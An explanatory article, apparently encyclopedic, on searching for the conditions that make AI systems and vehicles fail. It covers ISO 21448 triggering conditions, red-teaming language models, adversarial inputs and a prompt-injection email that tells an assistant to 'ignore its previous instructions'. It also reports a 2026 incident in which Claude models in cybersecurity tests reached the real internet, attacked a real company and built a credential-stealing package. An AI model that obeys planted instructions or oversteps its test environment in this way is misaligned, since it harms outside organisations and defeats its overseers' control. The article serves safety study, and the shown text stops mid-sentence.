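# Adversarial and naturally occurring triggering conditions in the search for AI failures

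## How engineers search for the conditions that make an AI system fail

Failure search is the automated search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves unacceptably. Engineers use it on driving software, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and the language models behind chatbots. They rely on it because they can rarely prove that a system meets a requirement in every possible case. Such mathematical proof, called formal verification, scales badly to large systems. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, conclude that for large, complex systems the only feasible option is often to treat the system as a black box, which means feeding it inputs and observing its behavior while ignoring its internals. (A cyber-physical system combines software with a physical machine, such as a car or an aircraft.) Random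 testing also works poorly, because a mature system may fail so seldom that random trials hardly ever find a failure.

Low sun could prevent a car that sees only through cameras from detecting a pedestrian in its lane. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating a similar problem in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. According to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, she had left her car on a highway to guide other drivers past an earlier crash caused by blinding glare. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine incidents. NHTSA's second summary under the same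 title (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect that conditions had impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The investigation is still open. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some of the agency's questions.

The other example is a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. A parent writes that a child with type 1 diabetes has a blood glucose of 340 mg/dL and asks what to do right now. The chatbot recommends giving insulin immediately, without clearly warning about insulin the child may already have had. Rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours, so another dose soon after the last can push the level dangerously low. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model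 Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, wrote 120 such questions by combining six glucose readings with twenty descriptions of a child. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best performer, gave the potentially dangerous advice in 34.2% of replies. ChatGPT's consumer interface, which the team tested on 50 of the questions, gave it in 98%. When the question mentioned a recent insulin dose or meal, the failure became very rare in all four models tested this way. The questions were synthetic, so the percentages do not measure how often real parents get such advice.

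### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

The camera works to its specification and the chatbot runs as its developers built it, so nothing is broken in either example. Car makers have a vocabulary for this kind of failure in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published it as a companion to ISO 26262, its older standard on faults. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the older standard rests on the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A camera-based car in low sun can do exactly what it was designed to do and still be unsafe.

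ISO 21448 distinguishes a system's weakness from the circumstances that expose it. It calls the weakness a functional insufficiency, which can be either a performance insufficiency or an insufficiency of specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's short range or a detector's poor accuracy. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers specified, such as a road sign that the system cannot handle because nobody listed it. The circumstances are called the triggering condition, a "specific condition of a scenario" that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The performance insufficiency is the low accuracy of perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the confusion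 on that stretch of road.

In the low-sun case, the performance insufficiency is the limited ability of the camera and detector to pick out a person against glare. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains that the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, so here it includes the pedestrian as well as the sun. The paper also distinguishes an error from a hazard. If the detector makes an error and misses the pedestrian in a single camera frame, the car can brake a little harder a moment later. The miss becomes a hazard if it persists as the car approaches, until braking can no longer make up for it. The same glare can also expose a second weakness, in the software that should detect when glare has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's investigation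 centres on this second weakness.

ISO wrote these definitions for road vehicles, so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation. In the insulin case, the triggering condition is a question that includes a glucose reading but omits the last dose. The omission is easy to overlook because nothing in the text looks odd. The model has a performance insufficiency if the developer required it to check for recent insulin and it often fails to, or a specification insufficiency if nobody wrote that requirement. Either way, a failure search finds triggering conditions, and engineers then have to work back to the insufficiency, which may have many other triggering conditions that the search missed.

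### The parts of a failure search

A failure search needs a system to test, a supply of inputs, a test that decides what counts as failure, and a method for choosing what to try next. Corso and colleagues supply a notation for these parts. In a driving simulator the inputs are disturbances, meaning quantities that the tested system does not control: the angle of the sun, noise in the camera image, the pedestrian's steps. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the whole sequence of disturbances in one simulated run and $\mathbf{s}$ for the sequence of states that follows, including where the car and the pedestrian are at each moment. With the system and the simulated environment held fixed, the disturbances alone determine what happens:

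$$\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x}).$$

For a chatbot, $\mathbf{x}$ is a message or a conversation and the outcome is the reply. The notation fits slightly less well here because language models usually sample their replies at random, so the same insulin question can get a safe answer on one try and a dangerous one on the next.

Engineers define failure with a safety property, written $\psi$, and count any run outside $\psi$ as a failure. In aviation, the property might be that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, which a program can check mechanically. It is harder to determine whether a text reply satisfies a safety property. Healey and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to judge whether a reply recommended an immediate dose, whether it warned against doses piling up, and whether the warning concerned insulin already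 in the child's body. A human annotator checked a sample of the verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the judge and the annotator scored 0.94 on whether a reply failed overall, but 0.74 on whether a warning was adequate.

The crudest search method is to try inputs at random. Testers do better with a cost function, a number that shows how close a run came to failing. For a self-driving car, it could be the smallest distance between the bumper and a pedestrian. Suppose the car comes within four metres of the pedestrian in a simulated run with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, and within two metres in another with the sun at 15 degrees. An optimisation algorithm then tries lower angles, varies the pedestrian's path around the most dangerous runs so far, and continues until the distance reaches zero. Corso and colleagues describe alternatives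 that also use the state of the simulation during the run. Path-planning algorithms grow a tree of partial runs towards a crash, while reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks the next disturbance based on the current state. Reinforcement learning is better suited to long scenarios, because the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run and a planner's tree can become too large to build.

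### Three tasks, two of which need a prior

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things that testers may want from all this. Falsification asks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

Most-likely failure analysis asks for the failure with the highest likelihood, where $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the prior over inputs, a probability distribution that states how likely each input is to occur in use:

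$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

Adaptive stress testing, a method that researchers have used on both cars and aircraft, belongs to this task. Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise, so $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of runs that fail when inputs are drawn from $p$.

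The prior appears in the second and third formulas but not in the first. As a hypothetical example, suppose the car misses a pedestrian only in direct glare, which occurs in one crossing out of 10,000, and in a burst of sensor noise just as someone steps out from behind a van, which occurs in one out of 10 million. Falsification succeeds if it finds either situation. Most-likely failure analysis returns the glare. The failure probability is the sum of the two, about one in 10,000. If the car moves to a town whose streets hardly ever face a low sun, direct glare might occur in only one crossing out of 100 million. The same software still fails in the same situations, so both remain valid answers to the falsification problem. But the most likely failure is now the noise burst, and the failure probability has dropped by a factor of about 900.

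Falsification still depends on the choice of search space, the set of inputs that the search may try. A random search also has to draw its inputs from some distribution, but testers use that distribution to find failures faster and don't claim that it resembles the real world. By contrast, testers who estimate the failure probability do assume that $p$ resembles the real world, and the accuracy of their estimate depends on how closely it does.

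The tasks also differ in what testers can conclude when they find no failures. If they draw about 30,000 crossings from $p$ and see no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million clean runs, so testers of very safe systems use importance sampling, in which they draw from a distribution where failures are common and reweight the results. Without a prior, testers can't infer a failure rate from any number of clean runs. They can instead report coverage, a measure of how thoroughly their trials filled the search space, which Corso and colleagues list several ways to compute. High coverage means that few large gaps remain between the tested inputs, but it doesn't show how often users will land in one.

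### Red-teaming language models

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. People did this largely by hand for language models until Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used another language model to write the test prompts. The target model answered the prompts from this "red" model, and a classifier flagged the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Gopher also served as the red model, and a smaller version of it, trained to recognise offensive replies, served as the classifier.

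The team began by having the red model continue a list of questions to ask someone. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the half a million questions this produced, for a total of 18,444 failures. To raise the failure rate, one variant showed the red model examples of questions that had already worked, and another fine-tuned it on them. The most aggressive variant used reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. It reached a failure rate of over 40% by repeating one kind of question. In that run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

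The same chatbot failed 3.7% of the time or more than 40% of the time, depending on how the red model chose its questions. Both figures estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$ with the red model's own distribution of questions in place of $p$, so neither is the rate at which users would have received offensive replies. Perez and colleagues wrote that a run without failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". They also warned that a biased red model will concentrate on certain topics and groups of people, which limits the variety of its questions.

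By 2026, the generator has usually become an agent that learns from each result during the test. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research framework in which a Challenger writes a probe, the Target responds and a Judge scores the outcome. The framework uses past scores to direct the next probe towards weak spots, while leaving room for risks not yet tested. The Target can be a model that uses tools, in which case the Judge examines its actions as well as its words. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, starts from short written instructions. An auditor agent talks with the target, invents tools for it, simulates their results and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained through self-play to find, among other things, prompt injections, which are instructions planted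 in material that another model reads.

These programs are all search agents that testers run to find failures, but the testers differ widely in what they say the agent represents. Corso and colleagues call the agent that picks disturbances an "adversary", yet their $p(\mathbf{x})$ models the environment, where a disturbance such as sunlight hiding a pedestrian is not deliberate. In *GPT-Red*, the agent plays an attacker who might control part of a web page but not the search tool that fetches it. Perez and colleagues insisted on well-formed questions because those represent failures that users may encounter, but they also valued difficult questions as a model of adversarial users. Zhang and colleagues state that their results show what the test policies discover, but not how often failures occur in deployment.

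Suppose a search agent finds the insulin question. The agent may have been standing in for a tired parent who forgot to mention the last dose, or for someone who wants a harmful answer and has learned what to leave out. The text and the chatbot's reply are the same in both cases, but how likely the question is and what the person might try next are different. To judge the risk, engineers have to decide whom or what the search agent stands in for.

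## Nature, ordinary users and attackers as sources of inputs

A parent and an attacker can send the same question about insulin, so engineers have to distinguish sources of inputs by how the inputs are selected. Weather and sensor noise affect inputs regardless of where a system is weak. Ordinary users choose inputs that serve their own purposes, while attackers choose inputs they expect to make the system fail.

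### Three selection rules

For indifferent nature, the rule is a draw from a probability distribution,

$$\mathbf{x} \sim p(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $p$ does not depend on the system's weaknesses. One way to check this is to imagine swapping the system for another with different weaknesses. If a city replaces its camera-only cars with cars that also carry radar, the evening sun still shines down the same streets at the same angle. Glare does not become more common because cameras handle it badly.

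*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists natural triggering conditions for the emergency brake of a robot vehicle that detects obstacles with lasers. Heavy fog can register as an object and set off the brake unnecessarily. Heavy snow can shorten the sensors' range until the robot detects an obstacle too late to stop. The team also rated how likely the robot was to meet each condition on a four-step scale, placing heavy fog one step above heavy snow. These ratings are a coarse version of $p$ and would stay the same for a robot with better sensors.

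An ordinary user has a purpose $g$, such as bringing down a child's blood glucose, and reacts to what the system has already replied. Write $x_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $y_t$ for the reply, and $h_t$ for the conversation up to that point:

$$x_t \sim q(x_t \mid g, h_t), \qquad h_t = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}).$$

A parent asking a chatbot about a diabetic child may leave out when the child last had insulin. The parent gives the time if the chatbot asks, but otherwise the dangerous omission remains. Swapping one chatbot for another therefore changes what users type, even though the users aren't looking for a weakness.

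An attacker solves an optimisation problem:

$$\mathbf{x}^* \in \arg\max_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) \mid K\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad c(\mathbf{x}) \le B.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the feasible set of inputs that the attacker can send, $U$ is the payoff from an input and the system's response $\mathbf{y}$, and $K$ is what the attacker knows about the system. The money, time or trial queries that an input requires, $c(\mathbf{x})$, must stay within a budget $B$. The payoff depends on the attacker's goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes untargeted attacks, in which any error will do, from targeted ones, which require a specific error. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the model's full internals to only the answers it returns.

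Attackers are usually less thorough than the formula implies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Apruzzese and colleagues of phishing pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping an image or stretching a company's logo. An attacker with a small budget and little knowledge of the detector has good reason to stop at the first trick that works.

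### A mixture with an unknown share of attacks

A public chatbot receives messages from ordinary users and attackers together. If $a$ is the share of messages that come from attackers, the traffic as a whole has the distribution

$$p_{\text{traffic}}(\mathbf{x}) = (1-a)\,p_{\text{ord}}(\mathbf{x}) + a\,p_{\text{att}}(\mathbf{x}),$$

and the overall failure rate is an average with the same weights. The attack term describes a single moment, since attackers change what they send when the defences change.

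Suppose the chatbot fails on one ordinary message in 100,000 and on one attack in five. If one message in a thousand is an attack, attackers cause about 95% of all failures. If only one in a million is an attack, ordinary users encounter about 98% of them. Attackers and ordinary users account for equal numbers of failures when about one message in 20,000 is an attack. A developer who doesn't know whether attacks are more or less common than that can't tell whether most failures happen to people who wanted them.

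Developers usually don't know $a$. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The cases show that $a$ is above zero for a widely used model, but not how large it is, because nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed. The share also varies between products. A spam filter receives many messages written to get past it, while a school's homework helper probably receives few attacks.

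### What makes an input adversarial

Much of the research on "adversarial examples" grew out of a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Many later papers therefore use the term for a small change to an input that the system would otherwise handle correctly. Gilmer and colleagues instead define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. For them, it matters "that an adversary supplied it, not that the example itself is somehow special".

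Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and as of 2018 they had found no compelling case. In their examples of real attacks, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright detection, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Spammers compose images from scratch, so there is no original for the image to resemble.

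Under this definition, how strange an input looks does not determine whether it is adversarial. A pedestrian in a T-shirt printed with a speed-limit sign may confuse a car's sign detector without knowing that the car has one, and that input is not adversarial. The insulin question looks ordinary, but it is adversarial if someone deliberately leaves out the last dose.

The drawback is that a program that filters messages can't observe who wrote them or why. It can only estimate, by Bayes' rule, how probable an attack is given the text:

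$$P(\text{attack} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{a\,p_{\text{att}}(\mathbf{x})}{(1-a)\,p_{\text{ord}}(\mathbf{x}) + a\,p_{\text{att}}(\mathbf{x})}.$$

If one message in 10,000 is an attack, and attackers are a hundred times as likely as ordinary users to choose a certain wording, a message with that wording still has only about a 1% chance of being an attack. A definition based on small changes is easier to apply, because a program can measure the size of a change, but testers learn little from it about whom to expect.

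Gilmer and colleagues' definition also distinguishes how a search agent works from what it represents. An agent that lowers a simulated sun until the car hits a pedestrian is maximising an objective, much as an attacker does, but it represents nature. The same low sun on a real road is not an adversarial input, because nobody put it there to cause a crash.

### Planning for the worst case

Engineers often plan for the worst case even when they expect no attack. The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced a rule for this into statistics in the 1940s, for decisions in which nobody can put probabilities on what will happen. Write $d$ for a design, $D$ for the set of available designs, $X$ for the set of possible inputs, and $v(d, \mathbf{x})$ for how well the design does on an input. Wald's maximin rule selects the design with the best worst case:

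$$\max_{d \in D} \; \min_{\mathbf{x} \in X} \; v(d, \mathbf{x}).$$

Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, applies the maximin rule to five options for protecting a public facility from natural disasters. Doing nothing is free but leads to $16 million in damage in the worst of five scenarios. The most expensive project costs $12 million and prevents all damage. The other three projects have worst-case totals, counting both cost and damage, of $13 million to $15 million. The rule therefore selects the $12 million project, even though it is the cheapest option only in the worst scenario and the most expensive in the other four.

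Now suppose the owner obtains good statistics showing that the first scenario, which does no damage, has a probability of 90%, and that the others have 2.5% each. Doing nothing then costs $0.8 million on average, compared with $12 million for the project that the rule selected. The scenarios haven't changed, but the owner now knows $p$ and may prefer a rule that uses it.

Textbooks describe Wald's rule as a game against nature, in which the designer moves first and nature responds with the most damaging input. The game is a way of stating the calculation. Wald wrote in 1950 that nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but that it may be reasonable to act as though it did, since its choice is unknown. An engineer who designs a car for the lowest possible sun is being cautious about unknown conditions and need not assume that those conditions are chosen to make the car fail.

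With a real attacker, the inner minimum is also a forecast. An attacker who finds one route closed may well look for another, whereas fog does not become more common because engineers have fixed the car's trouble with glare. Last year's weather statistics can therefore replace worst-case planning in a way that last year's attack statistics can't. The forecast is still often too pessimistic, because a real attacker may not be able to find the worst input or have the resources to use it.

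### Cases that strain the definitions

Researchers often motivate work on adversarial inputs with the example of an attacker who puts carefully designed stickers on a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues object that someone who wants a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks down signs, and some junctions that should have a stop sign have none. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with a missing sign whether or not an attacker removed it.

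Wind and dirt count as nature, and a saboteur counts as an attacker. For the car, a teenager who puts a band's sticker on the sign also counts as nature, because the sticker's design and position don't depend on how the car's detector works. The source still matters for estimating the risk. Road-maintenance records can show how often signs fall or become unreadable, but not how often a saboteur would strike. They also can't account for a saboteur picking a junction where the car is unlikely to notice cross traffic.

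Once drivers learn that a robotaxi always yields, some will cut in front of it to save time. They would wait if the car were more assertive, so they don't count as nature, which is indifferent to the system. Their selection rule is that of an ordinary user, because they rely on the car to brake properly and would be hurt if it didn't. A company that estimated $p$ from recordings of traffic around human drivers would expect too few of these manoeuvres, and its error would grow as more drivers learned that the car yields. Someone who brakes sharply in front of the robotaxi to be hit and collect insurance money is an attacker, though the car's sensors might record nearly the same movement as when a driver cuts in to save time.

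A prankster who stands in front of the car to keep it from moving is harder to classify, because whether a person is an attacker can depend on how the engineers have defined failure. If the safety property covers only collisions, the car does not fail by standing still. But a stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance, and Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. If the safety property also requires the car to keep out of these crews' way, a prankster who traps it in front of a fire station is trying to cause a failure.

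*A user who rephrases until the answer changes.* A nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a drug, receives a refusal, and tries other wordings until one works. The purpose is legitimate, and the nurse may think that the refusal was a misunderstanding. Yet by discarding every refusal and keeping the first answer, the nurse is running a small failure search. If each new wording has an independent 2% chance of producing an answer that the developer meant to block, twenty wordings have a chance of

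$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

An attacker who tried twenty wordings at random would have the same chance. The nurse becomes an attacker only when they decide to defeat a safeguard they know is deliberate, and the transcript may not show when that happens. Testers who send each question only once will underestimate how often even ordinary users get past a refusal.

*An ordinary user whose agent reads a planted web page.* Here a single input has two sources. The user supplies a request $u$, such as "find me a cheap flight", and an attacker has written one of the pages, $w$, that the agent opens along the way. The attacker usually has to write the page without knowing what any particular user will ask, and so chooses

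$$w^* \in \arg\max_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim q}\big[U(u, w)\big].$$

When a user asks an agent to read a web page that contains planted instructions, the request comes from ordinary use and the page from an attack, so giving the whole conversation a single label loses information. Testers can instead assign each input channel its own attack rate. If one page in a thousand carries planted instructions, an agent that reads fifty unrelated pages for a task has an almost 5% chance of reading at least one of them, even if every user of the product is honest.

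Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's AI red team, describe the same structure in an assistant that summarises email. A scammer who never uses the assistant targets its user by sending an email with hidden text, which tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. The attack exploits language models' difficulty in distinguishing instructions from data.

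### The 2026 Claude incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems, although nobody had planned this. The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

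Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead.

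The inputs came from testers with a legitimate purpose and from an accident in the set-up. The model's task was to attack, but nobody had chosen the connection to the real internet in order to make the model fail, so the situation was not adversarial in Gilmer and colleagues' sense. The security company, however, was attacked when its scanner installed a package that the model had built to steal credentials. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the model had built the package for its fictional target and did not know that the security company existed.

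In that first account, published in July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had read that everything was simulated and then encountered real systems. In September, Anthropic revised this view and identified two weaknesses in the models: biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

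The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but the model's written reasoning during the incident had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

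Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It already recognised that its target was a real company, and further proof made almost no difference. In unmodified replays it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut that to about 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

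In ISO's vocabulary, the accidental connection was part of the triggering condition, and the biased reasoning and recklessness were functional insufficiencies. Anthropic's July account emphasised the triggering condition, while its September account emphasised the insufficiencies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident that fits the September account better. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions when testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so an accident can expose a weakness that has little to do with the accident itself.

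Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a claim about $p_{\text{ord}}$. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar severity, but the transcripts came from sources such as red-team tests, other evaluations and training runs, so they are only indirect evidence about customers' requests. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope, so its earlier tests could not have revealed how they would behave in that situation.

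### Where ISO and Microsoft draw the line

Car makers divide these sources between standards. ISO 21448 covers weather, other road users and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use" (feature abuse). A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

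ISO defines misuse as using the system in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. Misuse can result from overconfidence in the system, but it does not include deliberate alterations or use intended to cause harm. ISO classifies misuse as direct or indirect according to its effect. A driver who switches on a highway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign, commits direct misuse, which can be a triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car commits indirect misuse, because sleeping doesn't cause the car's mistake but prevents the driver from correcting it.

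This covers the impatient drivers around the robotaxi fairly well, since ISO's overview of causes includes foreseeable misuse by "other road participants". The insurance fraudster falls outside ISO's definition of misuse because he intends to cause harm. The altered stop sign is harder to classify. Dirt on the sign clearly falls under ISO 21448, but a sticker designed to fool the camera is a deliberate attack. Because the sticker touches none of the car's electronics, a security team that thinks mainly about networks and software could easily overlook it. It may then be unclear whether two teams are responsible for the same misread sign or no team is.

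Even ISO's standards differ on which sources of inputs they cover. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), which covers scenario-based testing on limited-access highways, leaves out misuse. A revision of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and the draft's entry has the same scope statement as the 2022 edition.

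Microsoft's red team uses one framework for both attackers and ordinary users. It describes each operation by the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques used, the weakness exploited and the resulting impact. The actor can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user, and Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that the framework "does not assume adversarial intent". By October 2024 the team had used this approach in more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

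Because the actor is a separate entry, testers can record the same weakness once for a scammer and once for an ordinary user, without passing it to another department. The rest of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a weakness as a vulnerability that makes "the attack" possible, and they match techniques to public catalogues of attackers' methods wherever they can. A parent who forgets to mention an insulin dose isn't using a technique, so testers have to describe that failure in terms made for attacks. The actor entry also doesn't show how common a failure is, since a red team can record "typical chatbot user" next to a failure that one user in ten will meet, or one in ten million.

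## Which inputs the search is allowed to try

When testers choose what kind of user a search agent simulates, they also decide which inputs it may send. For example, an agent simulating a tired parent would ask about insulin in plain words, while one simulating an attacker who wants the same dangerous answer could also try role-play, encoded text or strings of random characters.

If testers could check every input, the attacker's larger space would be the best choice, since it also contains the parent's questions. If they can run only a limited number of trials, the larger space may be a worse choice, because they can use every trial on encoded text and report many failures without ever trying the question that a parent would send.

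### Five options for an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of inputs an attacker may be able to send. The sets differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what a person must still recognise in the result. Most of their cases involve images or sound, so most of the text examples below are illustrations of the same rules.

| Option | What the attacker may send | Image example | Text example |
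|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | A given photograph of a cat with tiny changes to its pixels | A given email in which an identical-looking Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin "a" |
| Content-preserving change | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A compromising photograph of a particular person, altered to get past a filter | A particular defamatory post, reworded or misspelled |
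| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguised face that security guards take for real | A fake product review that reads like a customer's |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Any objectionable picture that gets onto a social network | Any email that advertises the spammer's pills |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Nonsense characters that make a chatbot drop its safeguards |

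An attacker who can choose the starting point gets many more tries. A harasser who wants to humiliate a particular person has to get that person's photograph past the filter, but a troll who wants any objectionable picture on the site can submit one after another. If the filter misses one unaltered picture in 1,000, independently of the others, the harasser's picture has a 0.1% chance of getting through, while a troll with 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

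The right option can also depend on who is watching. Suppose a camera compares faces with a list of banned visitors while guards watch the entrance. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real face. If the guards go home, the disguise no longer has to look real, and Gilmer and colleagues would class the attack as unconstrained. A search that tries only realistic faces is then too narrow, even though the camera and its software haven't changed. Physical limits still apply, because the visitor has to make and wear the disguise.

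### Why small pixel changes match few real attacks

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules. The attacker receives an image $\mathbf{x}$ with the correct label $y$, drawn at random from the data, and may add a change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ of limited size:

$$\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta},\, y).$$

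Here $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, $\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_p$ measures the size of the change across all pixels, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that size. Of the five options, this setup is closest to the indistinguishable change, for which Gilmer and colleagues had found no convincing real case.

The limit on the size of a change is also a poor guide to what people notice. If an attacker shifts a whole photograph sideways by one pixel, a viewer will hardly see the difference, but nearly every pixel value changes, so the measured change is large. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original by this measure while one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged.

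Real attackers often have easier methods than subtly altering an input. Some papers imagined a driver who subtly alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly, so the driver would do better with a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs. Similarly, an intruder who has to pass both a face scanner and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the scanner.

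Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits to show how much a search limited to small changes can miss. The defence's designers had trained the classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit. The team drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit easy for a person to read. They needed a median of six tries to cause an error, without access to the classifier's internals or training data. When they instead changed only the background pixels, the defence failed on every image.

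One practical advantage of the small-change rules is that testers know the right answer for an altered image without asking a person, because a tiny change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the rules as a toy problem with easy scoring, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other settings. The best solutions trained directly against the size limit, and they did not carry over. Scoring was also harder than it looked, because a weak search for damaging changes makes a defence seem strong. Later attacks showed that 18 published defences were less robust than their designers had reported.

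### Neighbourhoods of harmless prompts

Searches meant to represent ordinary users often also start from a given input and allow only limited changes to it. In these searches, the limit has to keep the prompt close to something a person with a legitimate purpose would write.

*Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) uses such a search to look for what it calls secondary risks, in which the model completes the task in a benign prompt but adds harm on its own. The paper describes two types. In an excessive response, the model follows a correct answer with something harmful, such as deletion commands that could destroy data when a user asks how to free up disk space. In speculative advice, the model guesses at an intention the user never stated, such as when it recommends high-risk drug trials to a user who asks how to raise their income.

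From a benign starting prompt $\mathbf{x}_0$, the search may move within

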